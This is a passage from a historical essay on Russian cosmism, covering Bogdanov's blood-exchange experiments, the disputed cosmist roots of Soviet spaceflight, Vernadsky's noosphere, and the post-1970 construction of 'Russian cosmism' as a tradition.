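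The article was signed A. Gornostaev, which was Gorsky's pen name, so it is weak evidence of official interest. Gorky admired Fedorov as an original thinker and liked the idea of regulating nature, but he did not believe that people could become immortal. Siddiqi found no major work of the 1920s that considered Fedorov's ideas seriously, even though the press freely discussed telepathy and other fringe subjects.

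The police broke up what remained of the circle. They opened a case against Muravyov in 1929, and he died the next year. Gorsky spent much of the 1930s in labour camps and died in a prison hospital in 1943. Setnitsky returned from China in 1935, and the secret police shot him in 1937, during Stalin's Great Terror.

### Bogdanov's blood exchanges

Aleksandr Bogdanov (1873–1928) went further than any of these men by experimenting on living people. A physician and philosopher, he had helped Lenin found the Bolshevik faction and had been second only to him in it until they fell out over philosophy and politics in 1909.

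Bogdanov first described his method in *Red Star*, a 1908 novel about a socialist society on Mars. When a visitor from Earth asks how the Martians stay vigorous for so long, they explain that two people connect their blood vessels and exchange blood, and each gains something the other has. Doctors on Earth can transfuse blood, but do so only as charity for the wounded. The Martian guide suspects that people on Earth are too individualistic to imagine merging their lives this way.

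Bogdanov drew the theory behind the novel from tektology, his general science of how systems hold together. New Humanist's *From Soviet scientists to tech moguls* (2024) reports that he thought old age affects the whole body, so treating one symptom at a time cannot cure it. He reasoned that blood reaches the whole body and carries strengths each person has built up over a lifetime. If an old person and a young person exchanged blood, the old one would gain vigour and the young one would gain the immunity the other had acquired. Bogdanov did not expect old blood to age the young, because he thought young bodies could absorb and transform whatever they received.

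Bogdanov also had a biological model in single-celled organisms, some of which join temporarily and exchange material, a process called conjugation. Human beings cannot merge all their tissues, but he asked whether they could conjugate their blood. He called the practice physiological collectivism, since people would support one another with their bodies as well as their labour. He estimated that replacing as little as a tenth of a person's blood could change the course of their life for a long time.

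Some of this was reasonable, since blood does carry antibodies, but the recipient's body does not keep making the donated antibodies, and most disappear within months. Bogdanov's argument also requires that an exchange pass on benefits in both directions without passing on any harm. He admitted that an exchange could transmit disease, but he had no evidence that a young body would neutralise any other harm.

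It is doubtful that Bogdanov owed the idea to Fedorov. Sergeeva's *Physiological collectivism* (2015) lists Fedorov, Ernst Mach, Wilhelm Ostwald and Rudolf Steiner among the philosophers on whom Bogdanov based his method. Siddiqi, however, writes that none of the people who pursued immortality in the 1920s, apart from Fedorov's declared followers, cited him as a direct influence. In *"Physiological Collectivism" of Alexander Bogdanov* (2020), the historian Alla Morozova places the method within Bogdanov's lifelong belief in collectivism. She agrees with the scholar G. D. Gloveli that Bogdanov never promised eternal life. He hoped to slow or stop the body's decline and prolong the life of what he called a precious living machine, and he had no plans for the dead.

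Bogdanov bought equipment in England in 1921 and began secretly exchanging blood with a circle of friends. Howell (2011), reviewing Nikolai Krementsov's *A Martian Stranded on Earth*, dates the first experiments to as early as 1923. The participants included his wife, two doctors and several students. When the secret police arrested Bogdanov in 1923 on suspicion of belonging to an underground political group, he at first assumed they had found out about the blood exchanges.

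Two years later Stalin asked Bogdanov to organise a government institute, and the Institute of Blood Transfusion opened in Moscow in 1926 with Bogdanov as its director. Historians have suggested that Stalin wanted a blood service for the army, or an ally against his rivals. Morozova thinks the authorities more probably wanted to keep a gifted and disgraced politician busy outside politics. Party officials were also worried about their health after years of prison and overwork, and rejuvenation was in fashion.

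The institute had performed about 400 transfusions by April 1928, according to *Alexander A. Bogdanov*, a biography by its modern successor, the National Medical Research Center for Hematology. Bogdanov himself received eleven, five of them of 900 millilitres, nearly a fifth of an adult's blood. He tolerated them well and judged the effect satisfactory, but he was assessing his own treatment, badly wanted it to work, and had no untreated group for comparison.

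On 24 March 1928 Bogdanov carried out his twelfth blood exchange, with Lev Koldomasov, a 21-year-old student who had tuberculosis and had previously had malaria. About three hours later both men fell ill as their red blood cells began to break down. Koldomasov recovered, became a climatologist and lived into the 1980s. Bogdanov got steadily worse, dictated notes on his symptoms for as long as he could, and died of kidney failure on 7 April, aged 54.

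Rumours of suicide and poisoning followed, but Morozova concludes that the death was an accident. Infection is an unlikely cause, because tuberculosis and malaria do not destroy blood within hours. Many doctors now suspect a mismatch in the rhesus factor, a property of red blood cells unknown until around 1940. If Bogdanov was rhesus-negative, his earlier transfusions could have led his body to make antibodies against rhesus-positive blood. Those antibodies would have attacked the student's blood in both men, since the exchange went both ways. This would explain why both fell ill and why the first eleven exchanges had seemed safe. This explanation remains a conjecture, and the institute's successor still describes the cause as unclear.

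The institute lasted longer than Bogdanov's theory and, under other directors, became the centre of a national transfusion service. The service saved a great many lives by giving blood to people who had lost it, an ordinary, one-way use of transfusion that the Martians in *Red Star* considered minor. Krementsov therefore gives Bogdanov little credit for the service, but Andrei Vorobyov, who later headed the institute, insisted that Bogdanov deserved credit for creating the institute.

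### The case for a cosmist space programme

Space travel attracted much wider interest than any of these projects. Soviet newspapers and magazines of the 1920s and early 1930s carried hundreds of articles about it. Crowds went to exhibitions in Kiev in 1925 and Moscow in 1927, and the hero of the film *Aelita* (1924) travelled to Mars. Enthusiasts saw Tsiolkovsky as their prophet, and one of the organisers of the Moscow exhibition wrote to him that he was greater than Edison.

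Many popular accounts trace this enthusiasm and the later space programme to cosmism. In a 2011 *Telegraph* article, the film-maker George Carey wrote that it was Fedorov "who set Russians on course for Yuri [Gagarin's] moment of glory".

There is some evidence that Fedorov's ideas influenced Soviet spaceflight. He called for humanity to leave the Earth decades before rockets could reach space, and wrote that a balloon hovering over the ground would invite every mind to open a path to the heavens. Tsiolkovsky, whose rocket equation is fundamental to rocketry, also wanted people to settle space and take control of nature there. He saw Fedorov while reading at the Chertkov Library in Moscow. If Fedorov passed the idea to him there, the common task influenced Gagarin's flight through Tsiolkovsky's work.

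Tsiolkovsky's circle also overlapped slightly with the immortalists. Alexander Chizhevsky, who studied sunspots and history, wrote the introduction to one of Tsiolkovsky's works on rocketry and knew a telepathy researcher who had been a Biocosmist. Tsiolkovsky also sent Gorky many of his philosophical booklets. But these contacts were among writers and unorthodox scientists, none of whom built spacecraft.

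### The meeting in the library

Most of the story depends on one passage in Tsiolkovsky's autobiography, where the printed text has "met" and his pencil manuscript has only "noticed". In the printed text, published in 1939, Tsiolkovsky also recalls that Fedorov gave his salary to the poor. He writes that he now realises Fedorov had wanted to help him too, but that he was too shy to accept.

The 1934–35 manuscript strongly implies that the two never spoke. Siddiqi found that it also lacks other details in the printed version, so somebody probably embellished the story after Tsiolkovsky died.

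Later authors added much more. In 1971, Viktor Shklovsky published an article that is probably the source of the legend that Fedorov directed the young Tsiolkovsky towards space travel. B. N. Vorobyov, a biographer who had known Tsiolkovsky well, reported in 1940 that, according to the family, Tsiolkovsky learned about Fedorov as an adult, from magazines.

Even the journalist Konstantin Altaisky, who helped to spread the idea of Fedorov's influence on Tsiolkovsky in the 1960s, provides evidence against it. He claimed that Tsiolkovsky told him privately that he first heard of Fedorov's ideas about ten years after the book came out. That would be after 1915, whichever of the two volumes he meant, and Tsiolkovsky had published his main work on rockets in 1903. If Altaisky's report is true, Fedorov may have affected Tsiolkovsky's later philosophy but cannot have inspired his 1903 work on rockets.

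Tsiolkovsky credited Jules Verne in the second part of his study of rocket flight, published in 1911. Soviet censorship did not yet exist, so it could not have stopped him from thanking a Christian philosopher instead. He may have forgotten where he got his ideas, but his own statement is better evidence than a conversation he never described.

### What the engineers read

Siddiqi looked for signs of Tsiolkovsky's own philosophy in the work of the leading popularisers and engineers, since cosmism could still have reached the space programme that way. The engineers included Sergei Korolev, the chief designer behind Sputnik; Valentin Glushko, who designed the engines that carried Gagarin into orbit; and Mikhail Tikhonravov, another architect of the programme. All the popularisers and engineers praised Tsiolkovsky and quoted his work on rockets, but none mentioned his happy atoms. Two of the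 popularisers, Yakov Perelman and Nikolai Rynin, left them out even of the biographies of Tsiolkovsky they published in the early 1930s.

Silence in a Soviet publication proves little by itself, because an engineer who liked mystical philosophy had good reason not to say so after about 1930. Glushko had corresponded with Tsiolkovsky as a teenager, so he could easily have seen the booklets. Tikhonravov knew that Tsiolkovsky had a philosophy. In a note added to a 1970 lecture, he said that Tsiolkovsky's reasons for occupying space were in unpublished manuscripts, although Tsiolkovsky had published many of them himself.

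The memoirs of the 1990s are stronger evidence. Veterans of the programme published hundreds of them after censorship ended, and many attacked Stalin, Marxism and the Soviet state. According to Siddiqi, none contains any hint of a mystical or cosmist motive. Cosmism had been revived in the 1970s and was by then popular and patriotic, so authors had good reason to mention it. The main gap in this evidence is that Korolev, Tikhonravov and Glushko had all died by 1989, before they could write freely.

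The engineers' accounts of their reading point to popular science rather than cosmism. Korolev read Perelman's popular science books and exchanged letters with him. Glushko recalled that Perelman's *Interplanetary Travels* had set him on the right path. Praise was to be expected there, since he was introducing a biography of Perelman, but several cosmonauts also traced their careers to Perelman or Rynin.

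Enthusiasm alone would not have paid for a space programme. The R-7 rocket launched Sputnik in 1957, and a version of it carried Gagarin in 1961. Korolev's bureau had designed it as a missile that could deliver a nuclear warhead to the United States, so the Soviet government had a strong reason to build it whether or not anyone wanted to settle the planets.

### Inspired or accompanied

Siddiqi accepts that cosmic philosophy mattered to Tsiolkovsky. He writes that Tsiolkovsky's technical works are "sprinkled" with references to space travel as a victory over gravity, and that from about 1917 his mathematics and philosophy grew into a single body of work. In *Cosmic Rocket Trains*, a 1929 technical booklet on how rockets might work in stages, Tsiolkovsky also described humanity filling the solar system, and promised that conquering it would bring two billion times as much energy and life as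 the Earth has. The energy figure is about right, since the Sun gives off roughly two billion times as much light as reaches the Earth.

These two findings are compatible because engineers could use Tsiolkovsky's calculations without sharing his reasons for making them. His equation works the same way whether the goal is to perfect the universe or to deliver a bomb. The engineers could also adopt the general hope of living in space, which Verne and Perelman offered too, and ignore his ideas about atoms and the elimination of imperfect life. Siddiqi writes that mystical ideas "accompanied" the Soviet march into space but did not inspire it.

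That formula fits the engineers better than it fits Tsiolkovsky. Siddiqi writes that Tsiolkovsky worked out his reasons for going into space nearly twenty years after the mathematics. Yet Tsiolkovsky wrote the first version of his *Ethics* in 1903, the year of his main rocket paper, so some of his cosmic ideas may well have encouraged the calculations. In that limited sense cosmism did contribute to spaceflight, through the man who first worked out the theory, though it would be Tsiolkovsky's cosmism and not Fedorov's. He was not indispensable either, because Robert Goddard in the United States and Hermann Oberth in Germany independently worked out the same principles within about twenty years.

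After the Second World War, Soviet officials celebrated Tsiolkovsky with statues and conferences as a materialist and a friend of the revolution. They published his technical papers in bulk but left his philosophy aside. Cosmonauts kept to the same atheist line. In 1962 German Titov told an American audience that he had seen "no God or angels" during his seventeen orbits, and that no God had helped to build the rocket.

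## Vernadsky and the noosphere, 1922–1945

Vernadsky came to the question of humanity's place in the cosmos through the chemistry of rocks and soils. From 1922 to 1925 he worked in Paris, where the rector of the university had invited him to lecture on geochemistry at the Sorbonne. During these years he wrote *The Biosphere* and an essay on how people might one day make food without plants or animals. His lectures influenced the two French thinkers from whom he later took the word "noosphere".

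### Living matter

Vernadsky avoided the word "life" in his scientific work because philosophers and theologians had given it too many other meanings. He used the term "living matter" instead, meaning all the organisms on Earth at any one time. A geochemist can weigh this matter, analyse it and follow the elements that pass through it.

Living matter weighs very little compared with the Earth's crust, so its influence must come from constant activity over a long time. In *The Biosphere* (1926), Vernadsky described the zone life occupies as a "region of transformers" that turns radiation from space into other forms of energy. Green plants use sunlight to build sugars from carbon dioxide and water. Animals and most microbes live on what plants make, and all these organisms take elements from their surroundings and return them in different compounds. Angus (2018) explains in *Vladimir Vernadsky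 and the Disruption of the Biosphere* that life can reach only the outer few kilometres of the planet, so it has a finite stock of material and must reuse it.

Life forms a thin layer on the Earth, but it moves a great deal of carbon. By modern estimates, plants and algae turn about 100 billion tonnes of carbon into new growth each year. The air contains roughly 900 billion tonnes, so they take up as much carbon as the whole atmosphere holds about every nine years. Respiration and decay return nearly all of it. The small remainder sinks into sediments, where it has formed coal and oil over hundreds of millions of years.

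Life also changes the conditions for later life. *Vladimir Vernadsky and the Co-evolution of the Biosphere, the Noosphere* (Grinevald and Rispoli, 2018) gives Vernadsky's example of ozone. Photosynthesis releases oxygen, some of which forms ozone high in the atmosphere. The ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise kill organisms at the surface, so life can spread and release more oxygen.

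This part of Vernadsky's work has lasted well. In the 1970s James Lovelock proposed that living things help keep the Earth habitable. He had not read Vernadsky at the time, but later counted him among his most illustrious predecessors.

### Humans as a geological force

Vernadsky thought that only autotrophic bacteria, which make their own food from inorganic substances, rivalled humans in chemical influence. According to Aksenov (2023), in *Vernadsky on Human Autotrophy as a Sign of Human Evolution*, Vernadsky attributed this influence to how fast the bacteria reproduce. With unlimited food, a bacterium that divided every hour would have nearly 17 million descendants after a day.

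Vernadsky wrote in 1925 that "reason changes everything," because people use the matter around them for the needs of their society as well as for building their bodies. Humans breed slowly and together weigh very little, so their influence comes from using materials they never eat. A cow moves the elements in its grass, water and air, but a city also moves iron, copper, limestone and coal.

Vernadsky gave examples in *Scientific Thought as a Planetary Phenomenon*, written in the late 1930s. Over the previous five hundred years, people had explored every part of the Earth's surface and mastered steam, electricity and radioactivity. They had found uses for all the chemical elements. Their drills had gone kilometres into the crust, and their aircraft had climbed more than 20 kilometres above it. The range of the movement had grown along with its speed.

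In October 1913 Vernadsky visited the nickel mines at Sudbury, Ontario, and wrote to his wife that for tens of versts (a verst is slightly more than a kilometre) the land had become a wasteland, with all its plants poisoned and burnt. The smelters roasted sulphur-rich ore, and within months this released sulphur that had lain in the rock for well over a billion years. It came down on the forest as acid.

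Vernadsky had trouble explaining how thought could move matter. In 1925 he wrote that human reason is a great geological force but not a form of energy. By the late 1930s, according to Oldfield and Shaw's *V.I. Vernadsky and the noosphere concept* (2006), he was calling scientific thought a new type of "cultural biogeochemical energy", which other animals also had in proportion to their mental development.

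Vernadsky's first answer was better, because coal, electricity and muscles supply all the energy used in a mine, while thought determines where it goes, as a thermostat controls a furnace while using almost no power itself. Aksenov argues that Vernadsky was reaching for the concept of information, which mathematicians worked out only in the 1940s. This fairly describes what the theory lacked, but Aksenov goes too far in crediting Vernadsky with a basic principle of cybernetics, the science of control and communication, before that science existed.

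### The word "noosphere"

Vernadsky's lectures came out in French in 1924 as *La Géochimie*. Édouard Le Roy, a mathematician and philosopher, and his friend Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, both knew the lectures. Both were followers of Henri Bergson, the philosopher of creative evolution, whom Vernadsky met in 1922.

Teilhard seems to have been the first to write the word "noosphere", in an essay on the emergence of human beings that he did not publish. Aksenov dates the essay to 1925, though others put it in 1923. Le Roy introduced the word to the public in lectures at the Collège de France in 1927 and said that he and Teilhard had arrived at the idea together, so historians differ on which of them to credit. Vernadsky learned the word from Le Roy's lectures and used it in his writing in the 1930s.

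Le Roy and Teilhard cited Vernadsky's *La Géochimie*, which described humanity as a geological force, and Vernadsky adopted their term "noosphere" for the result. All three wanted to explain why humans, zoologically one species of ape, alter the planet more than any other animal. Le Roy wrote that humanity was "much more biologically potent than it should be".

Vernadsky and Teilhard disagreed about what the noosphere is and how it would develop. For Teilhard it was a layer of thinking substance around the Earth, in which separate minds draw closer until they converge on God at what he called the Omega Point. Fesenkova adds that Teilhard attributed the human intellect to a religious source, whereas Vernadsky did not address its origin because there was no scientific basis yet for discussing it.

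Vernadsky's noosphere, unlike Teilhard's, has no final goal. Grinevald and Rispoli describe it as a material system that depends on the Earth's chemistry as fully as a forest does. If every human died, the noosphere would stop, leaving behind its mines and an altered atmosphere. Teilhard could not accept that ending because he thought all evolution was heading towards a union that death could not undo.

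The two versions also need different evidence. A chemist can measure whether people are moving more nitrogen or carbon than before, but no measurement of the Earth could show that minds are converging on God. Teilhard's version nevertheless became far better known in the West after his main book appeared in the 1950s, and it influenced the biologist Julian Huxley.

### Cephalization

Vernadsky believed that the noosphere had been in preparation for hundreds of millions of years. His main evidence was cephalization, the growth of nervous systems, and especially brains, over geological time. He took this idea from the American geologist James Dwight Dana. Another American geologist, Joseph LeConte, had given the name "psychozoic era" to the period when mind became a leading influence on the Earth.

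The fossil record supports part of this. The earliest animals had no brains, and the largest and most complex brains appeared late. But a rising maximum doesn't show that evolution as a whole favours intelligence. Since no animal can have less than no brain, a lineage that starts without one and changes at random can only stay that way or gain one. The maximum will therefore tend to rise even if most animals do not become brainier.

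Many lineages have instead evolved toward simpler nervous systems. A young sea squirt has a simple brain, most of which it breaks down when it settles on a rock. Myxozoans, microscopic parasites related to jellyfish, have lost their nervous systems. Bacteria never had nervous systems and still dominate much of the planet's chemistry, as Vernadsky knew well.

The step from brains to science is even weaker. Oldfield and Shaw report the objection of Georgy Levit, a historian of biology, that there is little evidence for the inevitable evolution of an intelligence that produces science. As far as anyone knows, only one species has developed science, and people with brains like ours lived for most of their history without laboratories or mathematics. That single case shows that science is possible but gives almost no evidence about whether it was inevitable.

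### Food without other organisms

Vernadsky's essay *Human Autotrophy* came out in a French scientific journal in 1925. He compared humans with autotrophic bacteria, which make their own food, as green plants do. Humans are heterotrophs and have to consume what other organisms have made, but he thought science would free them from this dependence.

According to Los (2025), in *The Heuristic Potential of V. I. Vernadsky's Scientific Legacy*, Vernadsky reasoned that people were using up coal, oil and iron that had taken geological ages to accumulate, while their numbers and needs kept growing. Finding new deposits would only postpone the crisis. He therefore wanted radical social measures and new kinds of scientific advances. Energy would have to come from sources independent of life, such as sunlight and the atom. Chemists would make food directly from simple substances, without relying on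 plants or animals.

In the late nineteenth century, the French chemist Marcellin Berthelot predicted that synthetic food would transform people's diet within about a hundred years. Vernadsky was more careful and expected the change to take many generations. He thought nobody could stop the science behind it, though better methods could speed it up. Eventually, a new kind of autotrophic being would separate for the first time from what he called the monolith of life.

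The idea is physically plausible, though it would take an enormous amount of energy. A person who eats 2,500 kilocalories a day uses energy at an average rate of about 120 watts, so eight billion people need about a trillion watts in food, a twentieth of the world's current energy use. Factories that turned only a tenth of their energy into food would need about half as much energy as the world uses today.

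People have already made some progress towards synthetic food. Since 1913, factories have made ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and fertiliser made from it helps to grow the food of about half the world's population. Producing that food still depends on plants. Soviet chemists worked on synthetic food from the 1960s, but no country feeds its people that way.

Aksenov thinks Vernadsky's prediction has largely come true. He cites the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops after the Second World War, and says that science has ended hunger. Hundreds of millions of people still go hungry. He also attributes the new crops to genetic modification, but breeders produced them by crossing plants. More importantly, the Green Revolution made people more dependent on a few kinds of plant, while Vernadsky wanted them not to depend on plants at all.

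Los also quotes several Russian critics. One group called the idea a harmful utopia, because human beings are a product of the biosphere and their life outside it would have no meaning. Another argued that turning a heterotroph into an autotroph would reverse evolution. A third thought that an autotrophic human would need a body so different that it would really be an advanced robot.

Vernadsky's proposal mainly concerns industry, whereas the last two objections assume that the body itself must change. People would digest factory-made sugar in the ordinary way, and only humanity and its machines taken together would count as autotrophic. The first objection is harder to dismiss, because a species that no longer needed forests or soil for its food would have one less reason to protect them, although it would also have much less reason to clear forests for farmland.

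Vernadsky had a bolder hope that he left out of the published essay. On 17 March 1920 he wondered in his notes whether the human longing for "geochemical immortality" might be a sign of an adaptation already under way, which autotrophic humanity would complete. Aksenov takes this to mean a radical extension of life. The idea is strikingly similar to Fedorov's hope that people would both stop dying and draw nourishment directly from their surroundings, but Vernadsky wrote nothing there about resurrecting anyone.

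The Russian version appeared only in 1940, with cuts. The Academy of Sciences, which published it, added a note disagreeing with the author's philosophical statements.

### The conditions of the noosphere

In the early 1920s, when nobody yet knew how to release atomic energy, Vernadsky predicted that it would let human beings build their lives as they wished. He asked whether they would use it for good or for self-destruction.

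In his book of the late 1930s, Vernadsky connected the noosphere with social demands. He wrote that planned, united work to master nature and a just distribution of wealth were now on the agenda, and he tied both to an awareness of "the unity and equality of all people". He also argued, in a passage quoted in *The Noospheric Concept of Evolution, Globalization and Big History*, that since thought is part of the noosphere, its freedom should rank equally with the economic freedoms of socialism. This was a bold position under Stalin, whose censors kept the book out of print. It appeared only in 1978, with cuts.

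Vernadsky's last statement on the noosphere was a short essay written as the Allies were driving back the German army. His son George, a historian at Yale, translated it into English, and *American Scientist* published it as *The Biosphere and the Noosphere* in January 1945, the month Vernadsky died.

In his essay on the noosphere, Vernadsky called it the latest phase in the history of the biosphere and compared it with two earlier ones, the appearance of organisms rich in calcium and the spread of green forests. He wrote that humanity "can and must" rebuild the domain of its life by work and thought. He also wrote that people could face the future with confidence because "our democratic ideals are in unison with the elemental geological processes", and that the future was in their hands and they would not let it go.

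This is hard to reconcile with Vernadsky's 1938 claim that the remaking of the biosphere by scientific thought did not depend on human will. He called it a natural process whose roots went back hundreds of millions of years. If so, it is unclear what people control.

Levit suggests reconciling the two statements through the biologist Francisco Ayala's notion of indeterminate natural teleology, a process that has a direction but no fixed end. On this reading, nature has made human influence on the planet unavoidable, and people decide what form it takes. This makes Vernadsky consistent but undermines his confidence, because a geological process with an open outcome can't guarantee a good one.

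### Fact, forecast or hope

Vernadsky insisted that the noosphere was an "empirical generalization", a summary of established facts, rather than a mystery or an article of faith. He was right about one part of the idea: humans have become a major geological force, and the evidence is much stronger now than in 1945. Carbon dioxide in the air, for example, has risen by about half since the eighteenth century, mainly because people burn coal, oil and gas.

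Vernadsky predicted that science would increasingly direct this force. So far it has done so in some cases, but scientific knowledge has not always been enough. Human thought caused the rise in carbon dioxide but has not controlled it. Scientists understand the rise very well and have warned about it for decades, yet it has continued. Governments did act on scientists' warnings about the ozone layer. They agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it, and the layer is slowly recovering.

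Vernadsky's belief that the outcome would be good was a hope. He held that evolution tends to increase the movement of atoms through living things, and science may well increase it further. But Levit denies that his principle is a universal law of nature. Even if it were, moving more atoms, as the smelters at Sudbury did, is not the same as making anyone better off.

About 2.3 billion years ago, oxygen from photosynthetic bacteria began to build up in the air. This made animals possible much later, but oxygen was poisonous to many of the organisms then alive. An observer at the time could have described the trend correctly without being able to tell from it whether the change was good, or for whom.

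The war raises the same difficulty for Vernadsky's remark about democracy. Germany also had chemists, engineers and factories. If it had won, human thought and labour would still have been transforming the planet, so the noosphere would still have arrived by his geological definition. His reasons for preferring democracy were good, but they were moral, and he did not need geology to support them.

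Defenders of the idea reply that it has since become reality. In *V. I. Vernadsky* (2021), Aksenov argues that the noosphere is "a real practice of modern informational humanity" and cites the Sustainable Development Goals that the United Nations adopted in 2015. Their adoption shows that governments can agree on a plan for the whole planet, but not that they will carry it out.

The Russian state has used the word "noosphere" more loosely. A 1996 presidential decree equated sustainable development with the arrival of the noosphere, when spiritual values in harmony with the environment would become the main measure of wealth. Oldfield and Shaw point out that such documents don't make clear what the noosphere is or how to bring it about. They suspect that Vernadsky's name was useful to a country that had serious environmental problems and wanted to improve its image. The decree also changed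 Vernadsky's meaning, since he thought science would create the noosphere and doubted that religion or philosophy could.

Vernadsky's optimism is easier to defend as a decision than as a prediction. He was an old man writing during the Second World War, and he had reason to tell his readers that they could still shape the future. His "must" expresses a duty, which can hold even when success is uncertain.

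### What Earth scientists kept

Earth scientists adopted Vernadsky's concept of the biosphere but mostly did not adopt his concept of the noosphere. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson, who had helped to get Vernadsky's work published in English, wrote the opening article for a special issue of *Scientific American* on the biosphere in 1970, and "biosphere" is now a standard term. "Noosphere" is now used mainly in philosophy, in writing about the internet and in Russian environmental thought.

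The word "noosphere" combines a description with a judgement, because saying that the Earth has entered a sphere of mind suggests that reason is in charge. *Vernadsky's Biosphere, Teilhard's Noosphere, and Lovelock's Gaia* (1987) treats the noosphere and Gaia as rival symbols, one centred on humans and the other on nature. It predicts that better measurements of the biosphere could make the contest irrelevant. This has largely happened, and a researcher measuring how much nitrogen runs off farmland into the sea, for example, needs neither symbol.

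Scientists now usually call the period of human dominance the Anthropocene, a name that the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen made popular from 2000. Geologists voted in 2024 not to make it an official epoch, but the name remains in wide use. Like "noosphere", it refers to humans as a geological force, but it does not imply that they act wisely. Grinevald and Rispoli doubt that Vernadsky was a forerunner of the idea, because he expected the change to bring a new morality and a new humanism, whereas writers on the Anthropocene mostly describe damage. He did, however, anticipate the basic observation that humans had become a geological force.

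### Equality without a ranking

Vernadsky connected the noosphere with the equality of all people, and he never said in his account of cephalization that humans should make way for a superior mind. His theory could have led him to rank living beings, because if evolution tends towards larger brains, and brains give a species its power over the planet, it is easy to conclude that beings with larger brains should replace those with smaller ones. Tsiolkovsky reached a similar conclusion from different premises.

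Vernadsky expected people to change. In a 1914 lecture course he said that if history contains real progress, it must involve a deep transformation of human personality into something "new, unknown, now alien to us". Autotrophic humanity would be a further change of this kind. In both cases, existing humanity develops into something else through its own work. He described no second group that would replace it, and he gave no test for deciding whose descendants should exist.

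Vernadsky did not take these ideas from Fedorov, of whom he had probably never heard. He named his sources freely, and apart from Bergson and Le Roy they were nearly all scientists. Times Higher Education's *An early fan of Mother Earth from Mother Russia*, a review of the English edition of *The Biosphere*, calls it surprising that the foreword, introduction and index never mention Vernadsky as a follower of cosmism. The omission is reasonable, because no movement of that name existed in 1926.

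<!-- Note to the editor: S3, the Russian text of the wartime essay, is not used, because the researcher's note leaves its use for you to confirm. The essay is told from Oldfield and Shaw's quotations instead. S6 and S7 were labelled "Фёдоров" by mistake and are named here by their actual authors, Aksenov and Los. -->

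## How separate thinkers became one tradition, 1970–2026

In 1970, Renata Galtseva's article in the fifth volume of the Soviet *Philosophical Encyclopedia* placed Vernadsky, who had died 25 years earlier, in a movement he had never heard of. Siddiqi thinks it was probably the first publication to use the term "Russian cosmism". Galtseva described cosmism as the view that humanity and the universe form one self-regulating system, which reason should transform. This description fits Vernadsky fairly well, although he wrote mostly about the Earth. It leaves out the resurrection of the dead, which mattered most to Fedorov, and the idea that atoms can feel, which mattered most to Tsiolkovsky.

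*Meaningful Metamorphoses of the Term "Cosmism"* (Mapelman, 2023) cites the linguist N. V. Kozlovskaya, who traced the word "cosmism" in Russian to 1904. The earliest use with a known source is in a 1908 book by Anatoly Lunacharsky, a Bolshevik critic who later ran Soviet education. Mapelman also reports a mention of "Russian cosmism" from 1949, so the phrase existed before it entered scholarly use in 1970.

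Lunacharsky used "cosmist" to mean almost the opposite of what it means now. His cosmist believed in a perfect and eternal order that people had to fit into or perish. If a man could not be happy in it, "so much the worse for him". Lunacharsky expected conservatives to use this belief against workers who wanted to change the world. By his definition, Fedorov was not a cosmist, because he thought the universe would not deserve the name "cosmos" until people had put it in order.

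### Kaluga and Moscow

The revival began with Tsiolkovsky. The Soviet state already honoured him as a pioneer of rocketry, but the two leading histories of Russian philosophy, published around 1950, did not mention him. From 1966, scholars and enthusiasts met every September in Kaluga for the Tsiolkovsky Readings. Nikolai Gavriushin, a young philology graduate, spoke there in 1970 and published his talk in 1972 as "From the History of Russian Cosmism".

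The Readings soon drew hundreds of people. They were partly hero worship, but Hagemeister adds that they gave mystics and other non-conforming thinkers a place to meet and speak. Speakers have given more than 500 papers in the section on the philosophy of space alone.

The revival also added to Tsiolkovsky's doctrine. In 1977 a popular science magazine printed a text by his friend Chizhevsky, who had died in 1964. It attributed to Tsiolkovsky a theory of cosmic eras in which perfected human beings would eventually lose their bodies and become a form of radiation. A later edition of the text differs substantially from the first. When Hagemeister attended the Readings in 1992, participants were passionately discussing what this "radiant super-humanity" would be like. Chizhevsky is the main source for the idea, so it is weaker evidence of what Tsiolkovsky believed than the booklets Tsiolkovsky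 printed himself.

Svetlana Semenova (1941–2014), a specialist in French literature, did the most to revive interest in Fedorov. Filosofia's *Svetlana Semenova* calls her the first thinker after the war to popularise his teaching. In 1982 she and the philosopher Arseny Gulyga published a selection of his writings in Moscow. Siddiqi calls the editing rather hasty, but few readers had ever been able to obtain the original volumes. Semenova and her colleagues adopted the phrase "Russian cosmism" for Fedorov's programme, and other writers then found similar ideas in Vernadsky, Solovyov, Chizhevsky and Tsiolkovsky.

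By the late 1980s, historians of philosophy were using "Russian cosmism" as the name of a movement. In 1993 Semenova and her daughter, Anastasia Gacheva, published *Russian Cosmism*, an anthology of philosophical texts. An anthology makes thinkers easy to compare, but it can also make them look like colleagues, because a reader may not notice that the writers had not read each other.

As the literature grew, the label became vaguer. In 2003 the philosopher Vadim Kazyutinsky listed five meanings of "cosmism", ranging from a feeling that everything is one to a justification for the most inhumane and environmentally destructive features of modern civilisation. Filosofia observes that the word came to describe Russian philosophy as a whole. Mapelman complains that some writers now count anyone whose theories mention the cosmos as a cosmist. She compares this to calling Descartes and Newton religious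 thinkers merely because God appears in their theories.

### Likeness and influence

Gavriushin came to regret the movement he had helped to name. In a 1993 article, he questioned whether "Russian cosmism" had ever existed and called the term a "Trojan horse" that concealed theosophists, occultists and Christian heretics.

Hagemeister considers Russian cosmism a typical "invention of a tradition", historians' term for a recent creation presented as old. Siddiqi similarly argues that later writers took "resonance and echoes" between texts as evidence of an active movement in the early twentieth century. None of the supposed members used the name, and there is little sign that Fedorov influenced Tsiolkovsky or Vernadsky.

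Once the tradition seemed real, some scholars described links between its thinkers that had not existed. Hagemeister cites a 2009 biography by James Andrews that places Tsiolkovsky in a group of Biocosmists with Vernadsky and Fedorov's follower Muravyov, though there was no such group. The philosopher Boris Groys wrote that Tsiolkovsky worked on rockets to take the resurrected ancestors to other planets, but Tsiolkovsky did not expect any ancestors to be resurrected.

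In 1996 the historian Dmitry Shlapentokh described Bolshevism as a Fedorovian regime. Siddiqi objects that such claims depend largely on literary echoes. Shlapentokh (2018), in *Le fiodorovisme au début de l'ère post-soviétique*, still finds that the strand of Soviet Marxism whose followers hoped to make people immortal and spread them through the universe agrees well with cosmism. Such agreement would not show that the Bolsheviks took anything from Fedorov.

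Two writers can resemble each other because one read the other, both read a third, or both were thinking about the same problem. Popular science and theories of evolution were available to all these thinkers, so shared reading or a shared problem is often enough to explain a resemblance. Mapelman gives the example of E. Neovius, a Russian military engineer who argued mathematically in 1876 that humanity would have to expand into space. Neovius also worked out how to pay for contact with other planets and called for a universal language for talking to their inhabitants. He did this thirty years before the first volume of Fedorov's book appeared.

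### The case for unity

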